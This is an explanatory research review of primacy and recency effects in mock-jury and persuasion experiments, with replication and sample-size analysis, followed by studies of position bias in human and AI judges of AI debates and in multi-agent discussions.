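The belief-adjustment model includes such a contrast effect, and the murder case allows a test of it. When presented first, two incriminating pieces of evidence closed about 46% of the distance between the students' initial rating and certainty of guilt, while two exonerating pieces cut the initial rating by about 44%. If the pieces had the same proportional effect when presented second, the final rating would be about 61% with the exonerating evidence first and 40% with the incriminating evidence first. The actual ratings were 52.5% and 42.3%. The gap was about half of what the model predicts, mainly because incriminating evidence was less persuasive to students who had already seen the exonerating evidence.

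That shortfall could mean that early evidence weakens later evidence without outweighing it. According to Maegherman and colleagues, Charman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016 from experiments with DNA and alibi evidence. The first piece influenced how people evaluated the second, but the second had more influence on their overall judgment of guilt. Researchers might therefore find primacy when they ask jurors how strong each witness was, but recency when they ask whether the defendant is guilty.

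Giving more weight to late evidence doesn't always help the side that presents it. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* quotes an example in which the defence speaks last with an extremely weak case. If jurors concentrate on that weakness, recency leads to more verdicts for the prosecution. An advocate with a weak case might do better by going first.

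### What might change in a real trial?

#### Deliberation

The participants in the theft and murder cases decided alone, but a real jury discusses the case and delivers one verdict. Discussion might reduce an order effect if some jurors remind the others of evidence from early in the trial. It could also increase the effect, because all the jurors heard the evidence in the same order, so their errors would tend to be in the same direction and wouldn't cancel out.

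In Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's research on American juries, the verdict that most jurors favoured on the first ballot became the final verdict over 90% of the time. A jury could therefore magnify a shift among individuals, and the theft case gives a rough idea of how much. If each of 12 jurors independently has a 33% chance of voting to convict, about 6% of juries start with a majority for guilt. If that chance rises to 58%, about 61% do, so a 25-point shift among individuals becomes a 55-point shift in first-ballot majorities.

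The calculation assumes that discussion mostly confirms the first majority, as Kalven and Zeisel found, but their jurors had heard much richer cases. A direct test would show the same trial to whole juries, some in each order. Each jury of 12 provides only one verdict, so detecting a 25-point shift 80% of the time would take roughly 120 juries, or more than 1,400 people.

#### Longer trials

Mock trials can be much shorter than real ones, where jurors may sit for days or weeks. Participants in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* spent an average of about 14 minutes on one of its two studies and 8 on the other. The theft experiment took about 45 minutes, including questionnaires.

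A longer trial has more evidence, more repetition and more time for jurors to forget what they heard. According to *Ordering Proof*, American trials almost always begin with the prosecution's opening statement, followed by the defence's. The prosecution calls all its witnesses before the defence calls any. It also gives the final closing argument, so it speaks both first and last. Experiments that swap two blocks of evidence don't reproduce this arrangement. Engel and colleagues accept that the richer context of a trial might cancel the order effect they found.

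In European criminal trials, judges typically read a file summarising the government's evidence before any hearing, then question the defendant first and may mix witnesses for the two sides. Maegherman and colleagues worried that the file would give Dutch judges an early belief in guilt that later evidence would fail to change. They found no sign of this in their students, who had only minutes with the incriminating evidence before seeing the rest. They cite an earlier German study by Schünemann, which found that judges who received more incriminating information before the trial were more likely to convict. That study varied the amount of this information, so it isn't a pure test of order.

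#### Real stakes

Mock verdicts have no consequences for a defendant. Participants in the theft case earned €10 whatever they decided, and the law students could win a €10 voucher. People whose verdicts have real consequences might pay more attention to all the evidence. They might also react more strongly to a cruel crime or a sympathetic victim, and Engel and colleagues think order could matter more in such emotional cases.

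Engel and Glöckner found that people who had taken the role of prosecutor or defence counsel stayed biased towards that side even when they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. That bias came from a role and not from the order of evidence, but it suggests that stakes alone don't guarantee balanced judgment. Legal experience may not guarantee it either, since the legal professionals in Wojciechowski and colleagues' experiment also showed an order effect.

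Real cases also involve decisions about punishment, which order may affect differently from decisions about guilt. Conder, Jaeger and Lane (2023) told people about an offence and about circumstances in the offender's background that made it more understandable. In the first study, with 132 participants, the background information reduced the punishment only if people heard it before they heard about the offence. A second study, with 316 participants, also found that the effect depended on the order. Courts usually hear such information after they hear about the offence, when it may help the defendant least. People may decide how angry they are as soon as they learn what someone did, and then find it hard to take an excuse into account.

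A change in court procedure could provide evidence from real trials. Minnesota once gave the defence the last closing argument in every criminal trial, but later changed the law to let the prosecution reply, according to *Why Should The Prosecutor Get The Last Word?*. A researcher could compare conviction rates before and after the change with those in other states over the same years. The change gave the prosecution both the final position and a chance to answer the defence, so the comparison would measure their combined advantage.

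## Which findings have been replicated, and how far can the record be trusted?

Many teams have found recency effects, but they have rarely repeated one another's experiments closely. A direct replication uses the original materials and procedure with new participants, so it tests whether the original result was due to chance. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with different materials. If it succeeds, the idea probably applies more widely, but a failure may mean either that the original finding was wrong or that the new materials were unsuitable.

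Researchers also repeat experiments within a single paper, as Engel and colleagues did with the theft case. A repeated result is less likely to be due to chance, but it could still come from a problem with the materials. If something peculiar about Hans's alibi caused the order effect, it would have affected both studies.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests by other researchers of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The samples were usually large enough to detect the original effect almost every time. For 49% of the papers, the new result was statistically significant and in the original direction. For about 10%, it was significant in the opposite direction.

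The median effect size, measured as a correlation on which zero means no effect, also fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In an even contest, those correlations would correspond to order shifts of about 23 and 9 points. Some shrinkage was expected because the project retested only positive results. These averages come from many fields and can't show whether a particular order effect is real, but they are a reason to be cautious about one that nobody has retested.

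### The status of each claim

| Claim | Evidence beyond the original experiment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The side heard first generally has the advantage | Hovland and Mandell repeated Lund's test and found mostly recency | Failed as a general law |
| A gap between the messages favours the last speaker | Experiments on political news by several teams | Conceptually replicated |
| A wait after both messages favours the first speaker | No close test | Not independently confirmed |
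| Step-by-step judgment produces recency | Experiments with auditors, mock jurors and legal professionals | Conceptually replicated many times |
| Judging only at the end removes the effect | Two experiments agree, but several others found recency anyway | Disputed |
| Mock jurors' ratings of guilt favour the side heard last | The theft case, the murder case and the Polish cases | Conceptually replicated |
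| Mock jurors' verdicts favour the side heard last | A large shift in the theft case, no significant shift in the murder case | Mixed |
| Careful thought produces primacy and little thought produces recency | Mock-jury experiments that agree only in part | Not independently replicated |
| Chunking changes which people are prone to primacy | No independent test that varied order, chunking and motivation together | Not independently replicated |

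None of these claims appears to have been replicated in a preregistered study, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data. Preregistration makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives the desired result. The murder-case experiment by Maegherman and colleagues comes closest. They registered a prediction of primacy but found recency in the ratings. They weren't trying to replicate an earlier recency effect, but they had no obvious reason to favour an analysis that produced one.

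Recency under step-by-step judgment has the best support, because different research teams have found it with different judges and materials. Furnham's 1986 experiment was an explicit replication of Anderson's 1959 experiment. The main exception is Stone's 1969 experiment, which found primacy.

The evidence about how people judge the Polish cases comes from only one study, although two papers report it. Bessis and colleagues took their human ratings from Wojciechowski and colleagues' experiment and added new ratings by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. These new ratings test whether the effect extends to other kinds of judge, but not whether it would recur in a new group of people.

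The political experiments support only one part of the delay pattern, the last speaker's advantage after a gap between the messages. The 1960s follow-ups by Insko and by Wilson and Miller extended Miller and Campbell's design with new intervals and repetition, so they were not direct replications.

Saad's experiment with a stabbing case is the closest independent test of Haugtvedt and Wegener's theory of careful thought, and it supports the theory only in part. The theory predicts that people who enjoy thinking should favour the side they hear first, but in Saad's experiment they judged by the strength of the arguments.

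#### What replication databases cover

FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* is a searchable atlas that pairs more than 4,400 published findings with attempts to repeat them. Most of the classic order experiments are missing from it. FORRT's *Browse by decade of publication* lists no studies from the 1920s, so the atlas doesn't include Lund's experiment. Stone's isn't among the 11 entries in *Studies published in the 1960s*, none of which concerns the order of opposing cases. Haugtvedt and Wegener's isn't among the 38 on FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research* page.

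Their absence from the atlas is weak evidence that nobody has repeated them, because FORRT warns that its coverage is incomplete. Only 20 of the atlas's studies, less than half of one percent, date from before 1970.

Old experiments can still be replicated. The atlas records a successful replication of a 1961 experiment by McGuire and Papageorgis, which found that people who first read weakened arguments against their own view were less affected by a strong attack on it later. An experiment with two opposing speeches would be no harder to repeat.

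### Modern tests of first impressions

In 1946 Solomon Asch found that the first adjectives in a description of a person influenced people's impressions the most. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, retested this effect in five experiments with 2,882 participants in total. Participants heard a list of traits such as "fun, witty, and vicious", with the most positive trait either first or last. Overall, the results supported a small primacy effect.

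Sullivan also tested whether people favour the first words because they expect a speaker to start with what matters most. Some participants learned that a person had compiled the list, and others that a computer had ordered it at random. If the explanation were right, the effect should have been weaker with the computer's list, because its order had nothing to do with importance. Sullivan found no evidence for this explanation, which leaves the other proposed causes, such as fading attention.

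FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality* lists three replications of Asch's paper, two with mixed results and one failure. This looks like a poor record for primacy, but two of the three tested something else:

- Sullivan's experiments tested order. The atlas calls the result mixed because they supported the effect but not the explanation.
- Nauts and colleagues (2014), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, tested whether traits related to warmth matter more than traits related to competence. This is the recorded failure. The title of the effect, "primacy of warmth", has nothing to do with which trait comes first.
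- Pavlović and Kaiser (2024) repeated Asch's first experiment, which replaced the word "warm" with "cold" and left the order alone. The atlas records their results as mixed.

*Replicating Primacy Effects in Impression Formation*, Chartier and Fisher's consent form for a further test of trait order, describes Sullivan's work as a successful replication. This differs from the atlas because the two assess different claims. Sullivan's work supported the claim that early traits count for more, but not a claim about why they do.

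The primacy effect may not extend from lists of words to real behaviour. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), 1,395 people watched videos of others in ten situations and judged them. The researchers expected primacy and preregistered their analyses, which they ran on separate groups of about 200 people. Instead, judgments of the later situations were more closely related to the overall impression, which the researchers interpret as an effect of getting to know someone. However, they measured these associations rather than reversing the same material and comparing the results. If the later situations happened to be more revealing, they would have mattered more in any position.

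Even a firmly established primacy effect in trait lists wouldn't imply one between opposing cases. A trait list takes seconds to hear and comes from one source, and hearing "vicious" doesn't give anyone a reason to disbelieve "witty". Someone judging two speeches has to follow arguments, knows that each speaker wants to win, and may hear the second speaker attack the first one's evidence.

A small primacy effect in trait lists is also compatible with a recency effect in mock trials. The belief-adjustment model predicts primacy for short, simple material like Sullivan's lists, but not for trials.

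### What a count of studies can show

In their summary of earlier legal research, Troop and Lagnado cite one study that found primacy in the order of evidence, 11 that found recency and one that found both. If each of the 12 studies with a single direction had been equally likely to find primacy or recency, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

But the 13 studies are examples in an introduction, not the result of a systematic search. The Troop and Lagnado preprint, posted less than a month before the published version, cites only eight recency studies. The published version adds three, from 1959, 1971 and 1986. Both versions omit Stone's primacy result and the recency effect that Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli found in 1972.

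Some studies are also hard to classify as showing only primacy or only recency. The list counts Anderson's 1959 study as recency, although he found primacy as well. It counts Maegherman and colleagues' experiment as recency because of its ratings, but the verdicts showed no reliable order effect. The list also combines experiments that reversed the order of the two sides with experiments that moved strong or incriminating evidence within a trial.

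A similar list from research on judgments of cause and effect favors primacy instead. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* cites nine papers that found primacy and five that found recency, with two papers in both groups. It adds that these effects are usually subtle, which a count of papers would not show.

More generally, counting significant results can mislead. Suppose the true recency effect is an order shift of 10 points, and 40 teams each test it with 100 people per order. About 12 will get a significant result, almost always recency, and the other 28 won't. Someone who counts all 40 experiments might conclude that order usually makes no difference, while someone who sees only the 12 might conclude that recency is nearly universal.

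Journals and researchers have long favoured positive results, and inconclusive experiments often go unreported, so readers are more likely to see significant results. In a sample of 200 papers, the 2026 replication project estimated that 90% of about 3,000 reported claims were statistically significant.

This filter can't easily explain why most of the legal results show recency. If order had no effect, about 5% of experiments would be significant by chance, half in each direction. It would take about 240 experiments to produce 12 significant results, and about six of those would show primacy. The 11 to 1 split therefore suggests that the average effect in these studies is recency, unless researchers were much more willing to publish recency than primacy. That could have happened to some extent once psychologists came to expect recency, because a team that found primacy might have suspected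 a mistake. The split doesn't show how large the average shift is.

### How large a sample is needed?

When people give yes-or-no verdicts, the number needed in each order is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are a side's true rates of support in the two positions. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level.

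Detecting a difference between 45% and 55% requires about 390 people per order (7.85 × 0.495 / 0.01). Detecting a difference between 40% and 60% requires about 95 per order (7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04). Halving the order shift roughly quadruples the number of people required.

The experiments with opposing cases were mostly much smaller. Qiao and Lagnado had about 40 people per order in each response mode, Maegherman and colleagues had about 70 per order, and Engel and colleagues had about 110. These samples could detect a very large shift in verdicts but would usually miss a 10-point shift.

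Ratings are more informative, though small effects still need large samples. Troop and Lagnado's first experiment on the order of whole cases had 199 people, and they planned it to have an 80% chance of detecting a Cohen's d of 0.40. In an even contest, a d of 0.40 corresponds to an order shift of about 18 points. An experiment of that size would detect the equivalent of a 10-point shift only about a third of the time.

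Researchers can get more information from each participant by using several cases, as Wojciechowski and colleagues did with the six Polish cases. This helps most if a person's ratings of different cases are largely independent. Using several cases also makes the result depend less on one unusual case.

Recent persuasion experiments are often larger. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) studied messages about homeopathy that contained both a scientific consensus and isolated findings against it. Its three experiments had 1,124 participants in total, an average of about 375 each, which is still less than half of the 780 needed to detect a difference between verdicts of 45% and 55% in two orders.

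Testing whether an order effect depends on conditions requires even more people. Suppose order shifts verdicts by 10 points under step-by-step judgment and not at all when people judge once at the end. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in total. The same calculation applies to comparing careful and careless readers. A test of the chunking theory would need still more people, unless the effects were much larger than 10 points.

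#### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study has a large margin of error, so its estimate must also be large to be statistically significant. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published estimates will be too high on average, even if every researcher is honest and careful. The table illustrates this for a true order shift of 10 points, from 45% to 55%.

| People per order | Chance of a significant result | Smallest shift that is significant | Average shift among significant results |
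|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 22 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 30% | 14 points | 18 points |
| 390 | 80% | 7 points | 11 points |

If the true shift is 10 points, a study with 40 people per order that estimated it correctly would not be significant. Only studies in which chance added at least 12 points would reach significance, and on average they would exaggerate the effect almost threefold. A replication with a large sample would find a much smaller effect than those studies reported, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

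Flexible analysis can add to the exaggeration. An order experiment may measure guilt ratings, verdicts, confidence and the importance of each piece of evidence, and may also divide people by personality or response mode. A researcher who tests all of these has many chances to find a statistically significant result by chance alone.

The theft case produced the largest reported shift in convictions. Selective publication is less of a concern here than usual, because Engel and colleagues also reported the non-significant verdicts from their first study. But if the 25-point shift among jurors who gave a provisional verdict shrank by 58% in a replication, as the median correlation did in the 2026 replication project, it would be only about 11 points. This figure is an illustration, not a corrected estimate, because nobody knows how much the shift would shrink if this study were repeated.

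### Evidence from other message choices

There appears to be no meta-analysis of order effects in judgments between two opposing cases. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, including non-significant ones if the researchers can find them. It could estimate the average order shift and how much it varies.

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) is the nearest substitute. It reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering a total of 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of writing a persuasive message, such as with or without humour. None compared the order of two opposing messages.

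Most choices made little difference on average. The median correlation was about 0.10, or a difference of about 9 points in an even contest. The correlation was 0.19 for the advantage of stronger arguments over weak ones, and 0.23 for more evidence over less. It would be somewhat surprising if the order of the same material mattered much more than its quality or amount, although the comparison is loose because the studies differed in how far apart their strong and weak messages were.

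O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals. A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average effect, while a prediction interval gives a plausible range for the effect in the next similar study. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so a kind of message that was better on average could still be worse in a particular case.

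The choice most closely related to opposing cases is whether a message presents only its own side or also discusses the other. Across 107 studies, the average difference between the two kinds of message was almost exactly zero, but the prediction interval for the correlation ran from −0.28 to +0.27. In an even contest, a correlation at either end of that range corresponds to a difference of about 25 points.

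Order effects might vary in the same way, which would fit the finding of primacy by Stone and of recency by most later mock-jury experiments. But they might vary less, because reversing two speeches keeps their content the same, while adding a discussion of the other side changes the message.

In O'Keefe and Hoeken's data, specifying the conditions mostly failed to make inconsistent effects predictable. Within particular audiences or kinds of message, 97% of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values. When they specified two conditions at once, the figure was 99%. Conditions may work better for order, where Haugtvedt and Wegener hoped careful thought would make the effect predictable, than for the other choices O'Keefe and Hoeken studied. To find out, researchers would need many studies that measured the same conditions in the same way.

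## Do judges of AI debates favour the first or the last speaker?

One experiment suggests that people who judge AI debates favour the first speaker, but it couldn't fully separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the cases. Most mock jurors, by contrast, favoured the side they heard last. Among AI judges, some small models strongly favour the argument they read first, two GPT models give more weight to the evidence they read last, and Claude Sonnet 4 shows no clear preference.

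### Four detective stories

Liu and colleagues gave each of 369 participants a written debate about a detective story the participant had not read. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was the real culprit. Each debater took three turns, first describing the facts, then accusing a suspect, then rebutting the other accusation. Participants read the six turns in order and chose a suspect at the end (end-of-sequence judgment). A correct choice earned an extra $0.50. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical technique that might sway judges, such as jargon or extra length.

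The side that accused the real culprit did much better when it spoke first:

| Debates | Judgments | Correct when the culprit's accuser spoke first | Correct when the culprit's accuser spoke second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 369 | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
| Without a rhetorical technique | 72 | 75% | 32% | 43 points |
| With a rhetorical technique | 297 | 60% | 43% | 17 points |

In the debates without a rhetorical technique, 71% of judges chose the suspect whom the first speaker accused, compared with 58% in the other debates. The 71% figure is less reliable because it comes from only four transcripts, one for each story, while the other debates used 64. A few persuasive sentences in one of the four could have changed the figure a lot.

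#### Was it the order or the stories?

The gap could come from the stories rather than the speaking order, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues argue that this balance lets them estimate the effect of position without confounding, but with only four stories, the easier ones could easily have been given the same speaking order by chance.

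The judges' accuracy can't show which stories were easier, because speaking order may have influenced it. Two other measures don't depend on these judges' decisions. The first comes from the website where the stories were published, where readers vote on who is guilty after reading the full mystery, without any debate. The second comes from six AI models, which Liu and colleagues had judge every debate.

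| Story | Who spoke first | Human judges correct | Readers who blamed the culprit | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Culprit's accuser | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | Culprit's accuser | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Rival's accuser | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Rival's accuser | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

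The human figures are for judges who explained their choice in writing. The readers' column counts only guilty votes against the two suspects in the debate. The AI column covers only the debates without a rhetorical technique.

Readers gave the culprit an average of 68% of their votes in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first and 72% in the other two, so the pairs were about equally hard by that measure. The AI judges were right in 5 of 12 judgments on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second, the opposite of the human judges' pattern. The stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first were not easier by either measure, which makes a real preference for the first speaker more plausible.

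But a debate about a story can be harder or easier to judge than the story itself. In the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, 53 judges based their decision mainly on physical evidence, such as the marks that high heels leave in a carpet. In the other two stories, only three judges did. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges. So the culprit's accuser may have had more concrete evidence to point to in the first pair of stories, regardless of who spoke first.

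The small number of stories also leaves a lot of room for chance. Based on the accuracy figures in the table, 72%, 66%, 49% and 71% of judges sided with the first speaker in the four stories, an average of about 65%. If we treat the stories as a sample of four, the margin of error on that average is about 17 points, so the result is compatible with a very strong preference for the first speaker or with none.

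Liu and colleagues also report that judges chose the side that used a rhetorical technique 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. But the first speaker in each story always accused the same suspect, so this isn't independent evidence of an order effect. The same pattern would appear if judges found that suspect more suspicious.

#### Why the first speaker might have an advantage

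If the preference is real, the opening turn is a likely cause. The judges knew nothing about the story until the first speaker described it, and the researchers told each debater to present facts that favoured its own side. The first speaker could therefore shape how judges pictured the events. Similarly, in Wells, Wrightsman and Miene's mock trial, the defence did better if it made its opening statement early.

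Speaking second also helped less than it would in an ordinary debate, because the second speaker could not respond to what the first had just said. Each rebuttal instead answered a claim the researchers had fixed in advance.

The researchers could fairly easily have tested this properly by showing each story's speeches in both orders. The speeches didn't depend on each other's wording, so they would have needed little or no rewriting. With the same 369 judges, the researchers could have estimated the order shift to within about 10 points, at least for those four stories.

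### Human judges who saw both orders

Carro and colleagues showed their debates in both orders. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of claims about science and technology. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only supported research into them. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the two wrote at the same time.

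The experiments produced 507 human judgments under several procedures. In the simplest debate condition, 92 people chose between two claims, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. If the correct side spoke first for about half of them, a preference for the first or last speaker would help that side in one half and hurt it in the other, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

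Carro and colleagues report accuracy by argument order for AI judges but not for people, so their human results don't show whether either position had an advantage. An average of 58% could mean that people were right 58% of the time in both orders, or that they were right 78% of the time when the correct argument came first and 38% when it came second.

The data are public, so other researchers could test for an order effect. Across three of the human experiments, 324 people judged claims immediately after reading a debate about them. If half of them saw each order, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an order shift of about 15 points. It would also avoid the main weakness of the detective-story experiment, because the same claims appeared in both orders.

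*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) also used human judges, for debates about COVID-19 and climate change. It compared people who held mainstream beliefs about those topics with people who held sceptical ones, which doesn't measure the effect of speaking order.

### AI judges and the same arguments in both orders

Researchers who study AI debate have for several years guarded against position bias, the tendency to prefer something because of where it appears. Carro and colleagues cite Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) as precedents for swapping the arguments.

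Carro and colleagues found very large position biases in three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B. In some conditions, they first gave the judge a true or false general belief about the topic, to test whether a debate could change a mistaken judge's mind. For example, they might tell a judge, falsely, that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The table shows accuracy after the debate. Positive numbers in the last two columns mean that the first argument had the advantage.

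| Judge | Belief given | Accuracy, correct argument first | Accuracy, correct argument second | Order shift | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 83.3% | 42.4% | +41 points | +1.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 67.7% | 27.3% | +40 points | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True | 86.7% | 53.4% | +33 points | +1.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | True | 71.6% | 19.8% | +52 points | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | True | 86.2% | 58.3% | +28 points | +1.5 |
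| Llama 3.1 8B | False | 39.8% | 22.1% | +18 points | +0.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | False | 27.1% | 7.0% | +20 points | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | False | 11.7% | 3.6% | +8 points | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 90.9% | 96.0% | −5 points | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 7.1% | 9.1% | −2 points | −0.3 |

When given no belief, Llama and Gemma each sided with the first argument about 70% of the time. This is better evidence of a pure order effect than the human result from the detective stories, because each debate appeared with the same arguments in both orders.

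The log-odds column shows effects that are less visible in the percentages. With a false belief, Qwen's order shift was only 8 points, mostly because it almost always gave the wrong answer. In log-odds, its preference for the first argument was nearly as strong as when it had a true belief.

Whether a debate seemed to help these models often depended on the order of the arguments. When Llama had a true belief from its instructions alone, its accuracy was 81% before the debate. Afterwards it was 86.5% if the correct argument came first and 53.5% if it came second. A researcher who tested only one order might have concluded that debate improves Llama's judgment or that debate harms it, depending on the order used. For Gemma without a given belief, accuracy fell from 72% before the debate to 68% in one order and 27% in the other, so position bias accounts for much of its decline but not all.

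Position bias may also help explain an older result. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. Carro and colleagues report that, when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate offered little benefit over asking the judge directly, and could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters. A weak judge that relies heavily on position would lose accuracy, but it might also have trouble following the arguments.

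#### How firm is the result for Claude?

Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better when the correct argument came second, but the difference was not statistically significant with either belief. Each percentage for Claude comes from only 99 judgments. Combining the results for both beliefs gives a log-odds difference of about −0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.8. This rules out a preference for the first argument as strong as Llama's or Gemma's without a given belief, but not a moderate preference for the second.

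Even if Claude favoured the first or last speaker, this would also have changed few of its verdicts, because it was right more than 90% of the time with a true belief and less than 10% of the time with a false one.

When Claude wasn't given a belief, it was correct about 85% of the time before reading the debate, probably because the relevant facts were in its training data. A judge that can already answer the question has little reason to rely on the order of the arguments. But AI debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone, so this result is weak evidence about how Claude would judge them.

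#### Six models and the detective stories

The AI judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment leaned towards the second speaker, while the human judges leaned towards the first. Across the four debates without a rhetorical technique, the six models chose the second speaker's suspect in 15 of 24 judgments. If each judgment were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time, so the models' lean could easily be chance.

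GPT-4.1 Mini chose the second speaker's suspect in all four debates, which was correct in two of them. GPT-5.4 identified the culprit in all four, whoever spoke first. Four debates are too few to establish a pattern for either model, but they illustrate how a better judge could be less sensitive to order.

The debates with rhetorical techniques can't add much to this count, because the models' verdicts on them partly reflect how the researchers selected the debates. The researchers kept one only if it moved at least one of the six models towards the side using the technique and moved none away from it.

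### Evidence instead of arguments

Bessis and colleagues found a recency effect in both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with the Polish criminal cases. Its size differed significantly between the two models and people.

Random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain these effects. The researchers repeated the experiment with a setting that made the answers less variable, and the average ratings in each condition were almost the same, with correlations of 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2.

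Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from ordinary writing to give more weight to what comes later, even when the order is arbitrary. In such writing, later statements often update earlier ones or draw a conclusion, and people sometimes save their best evidence for last.

This explanation would not predict that Llama, Gemma and Qwen favour the first argument. But the criminal cases had no opposing speakers and the model rated guilt from 1 to 10, whereas a debate judge picks a winner between two sides that each take several turns. No model appears in both sets of order results, so the results don't show whether the model or the task caused the change in direction.

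The models also had to answer with only a number. Bessis and colleagues chose not to ask for written reasoning because it might have included intermediate judgments, which the experiment was designed to control. An AI debate judge could write an analysis before giving its verdict. That might make it less sensitive to order, or it might increase the recency effect, as the halfway rating did in both GPT models.

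#### Do stronger models have less position bias?

Several of these results suggest that more capable AI judges show smaller order effects. GPT-5.2 showed a much smaller effect than the older GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4 had no clear preference for the first or last speaker, while three much smaller models had strong preferences. The GPT comparison is more useful because both models judged the same cases under the same instructions. Claude differs from the small models in many ways besides capability, including its developer and training.

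An order effect that is smaller on average may still matter in close cases. GPT-5.2's ratings depended far more on which case it was judging than on the order of the evidence. If GPT-5.2 found the evidence clearly one-sided in most of the cases, order was unlikely to change its ratings. A useful test would choose debates for each judge so that weak and strong judges found them equally hard. If the strong judge still showed less position bias, its greater knowledge of the answers would not be the reason.

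### When debaters can change their minds

Order can also change an outcome by influencing the debaters. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), three AI agents discussed a multiple-choice question for four rounds, speaking in a fixed order. The agents had no assigned sides and no separate judge. The group's answer was the one most agents gave in the final round.

Each group consisted of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The researchers tested ten such combinations on about 800 questions, with the stronger agent speaking either before or after the weaker two. On questions where the two models had given different answers when working alone and the group ended with one of those answers, the group adopted the stronger agent's original answer 80% of the time when that agent spoke first and 59% when it spoke last.

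This 21-point advantage for speaking first comes from a sequential discussion, where each agent after the first sees what earlier speakers said. The weaker agents can adopt the stronger agent's answer if they hear it first. If the stronger agent speaks last, it faces two agents who may already agree, and it may give in.

A further experiment supports this explanation. When Xu and colleagues instructed the stronger agent to be less agreeable, its influence in the last position rose by about 10 points, nearly half of what it lost by speaking last. When they told it to be more agreeable, its influence fell by 11 points.

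The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Groups answered 68.8% of the questions correctly when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Order could affect accuracy only when the agents disagreed, and the stronger agent was not always right.

These results don't predict who will win an AI debate with a judge, because each debater must defend an assigned answer and so can't be won over by an opponent who speaks first. But speaking first could still matter if several AI judges discuss a debate before voting. When Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges deliberate, they guarded against this by showing the judges' comments in one order in the first round and in reverse in the second, so that no judge was always early or late.

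### Why simultaneous and sequential debates may differ

In *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker had an advantage in sequential debates. In their 2026 experiment, small models judging simultaneous debates favoured the first argument. The researchers conclude that position bias depends on both the judge and the format.

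These results are compatible, because the second speaker in a sequential debate has the extra advantage of answering the first speaker's latest argument. The first speaker can reply in the next round, but cannot reply after the final round.

In a simultaneous debate, neither side can answer the other's final statement, so any advantage from position must come from the judge's preference for the first argument or the second.

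The two advantages can be combined in log-odds. Suppose two debaters are equally good, the judge's preference for the first argument adds 0.4 to the first debater's log-odds of winning, and the chance to reply adds 0.9 to the second debater's. The second debater then has a net advantage of 0.5.

| Format | Log-odds that the first debater wins | First debater's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.4 | 60% |
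| Sequential | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | 38% |

The same judge would seem to favour the first speaker in one format and the second speaker in the other, even though its preference for the first argument stayed the same. The numbers are invented, but the apparent favourite will change whenever the chance to reply helps the second speaker more than the judge's preference for the first argument hurts them.

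This explanation also fits the possible advantage for the first speaker in the detective stories. Although those debates looked sequential, the second speaker couldn't respond to the opponent's actual words, so its chance to reply helped it less than usual.

Other differences between the two papers could explain the reversal. The 2025 debates were about subjective questions, while the 2026 debates were about facts. The models also differed, and some AI judges might favour the second argument in either format.

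Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which AI agents wrote their views independently and then read them together. When the researchers changed the order of the views, the later ones had more influence on the outcome. As in a simultaneous debate, no agent could tailor its view to the others, so simultaneous writing doesn't guarantee an advantage for the first argument.

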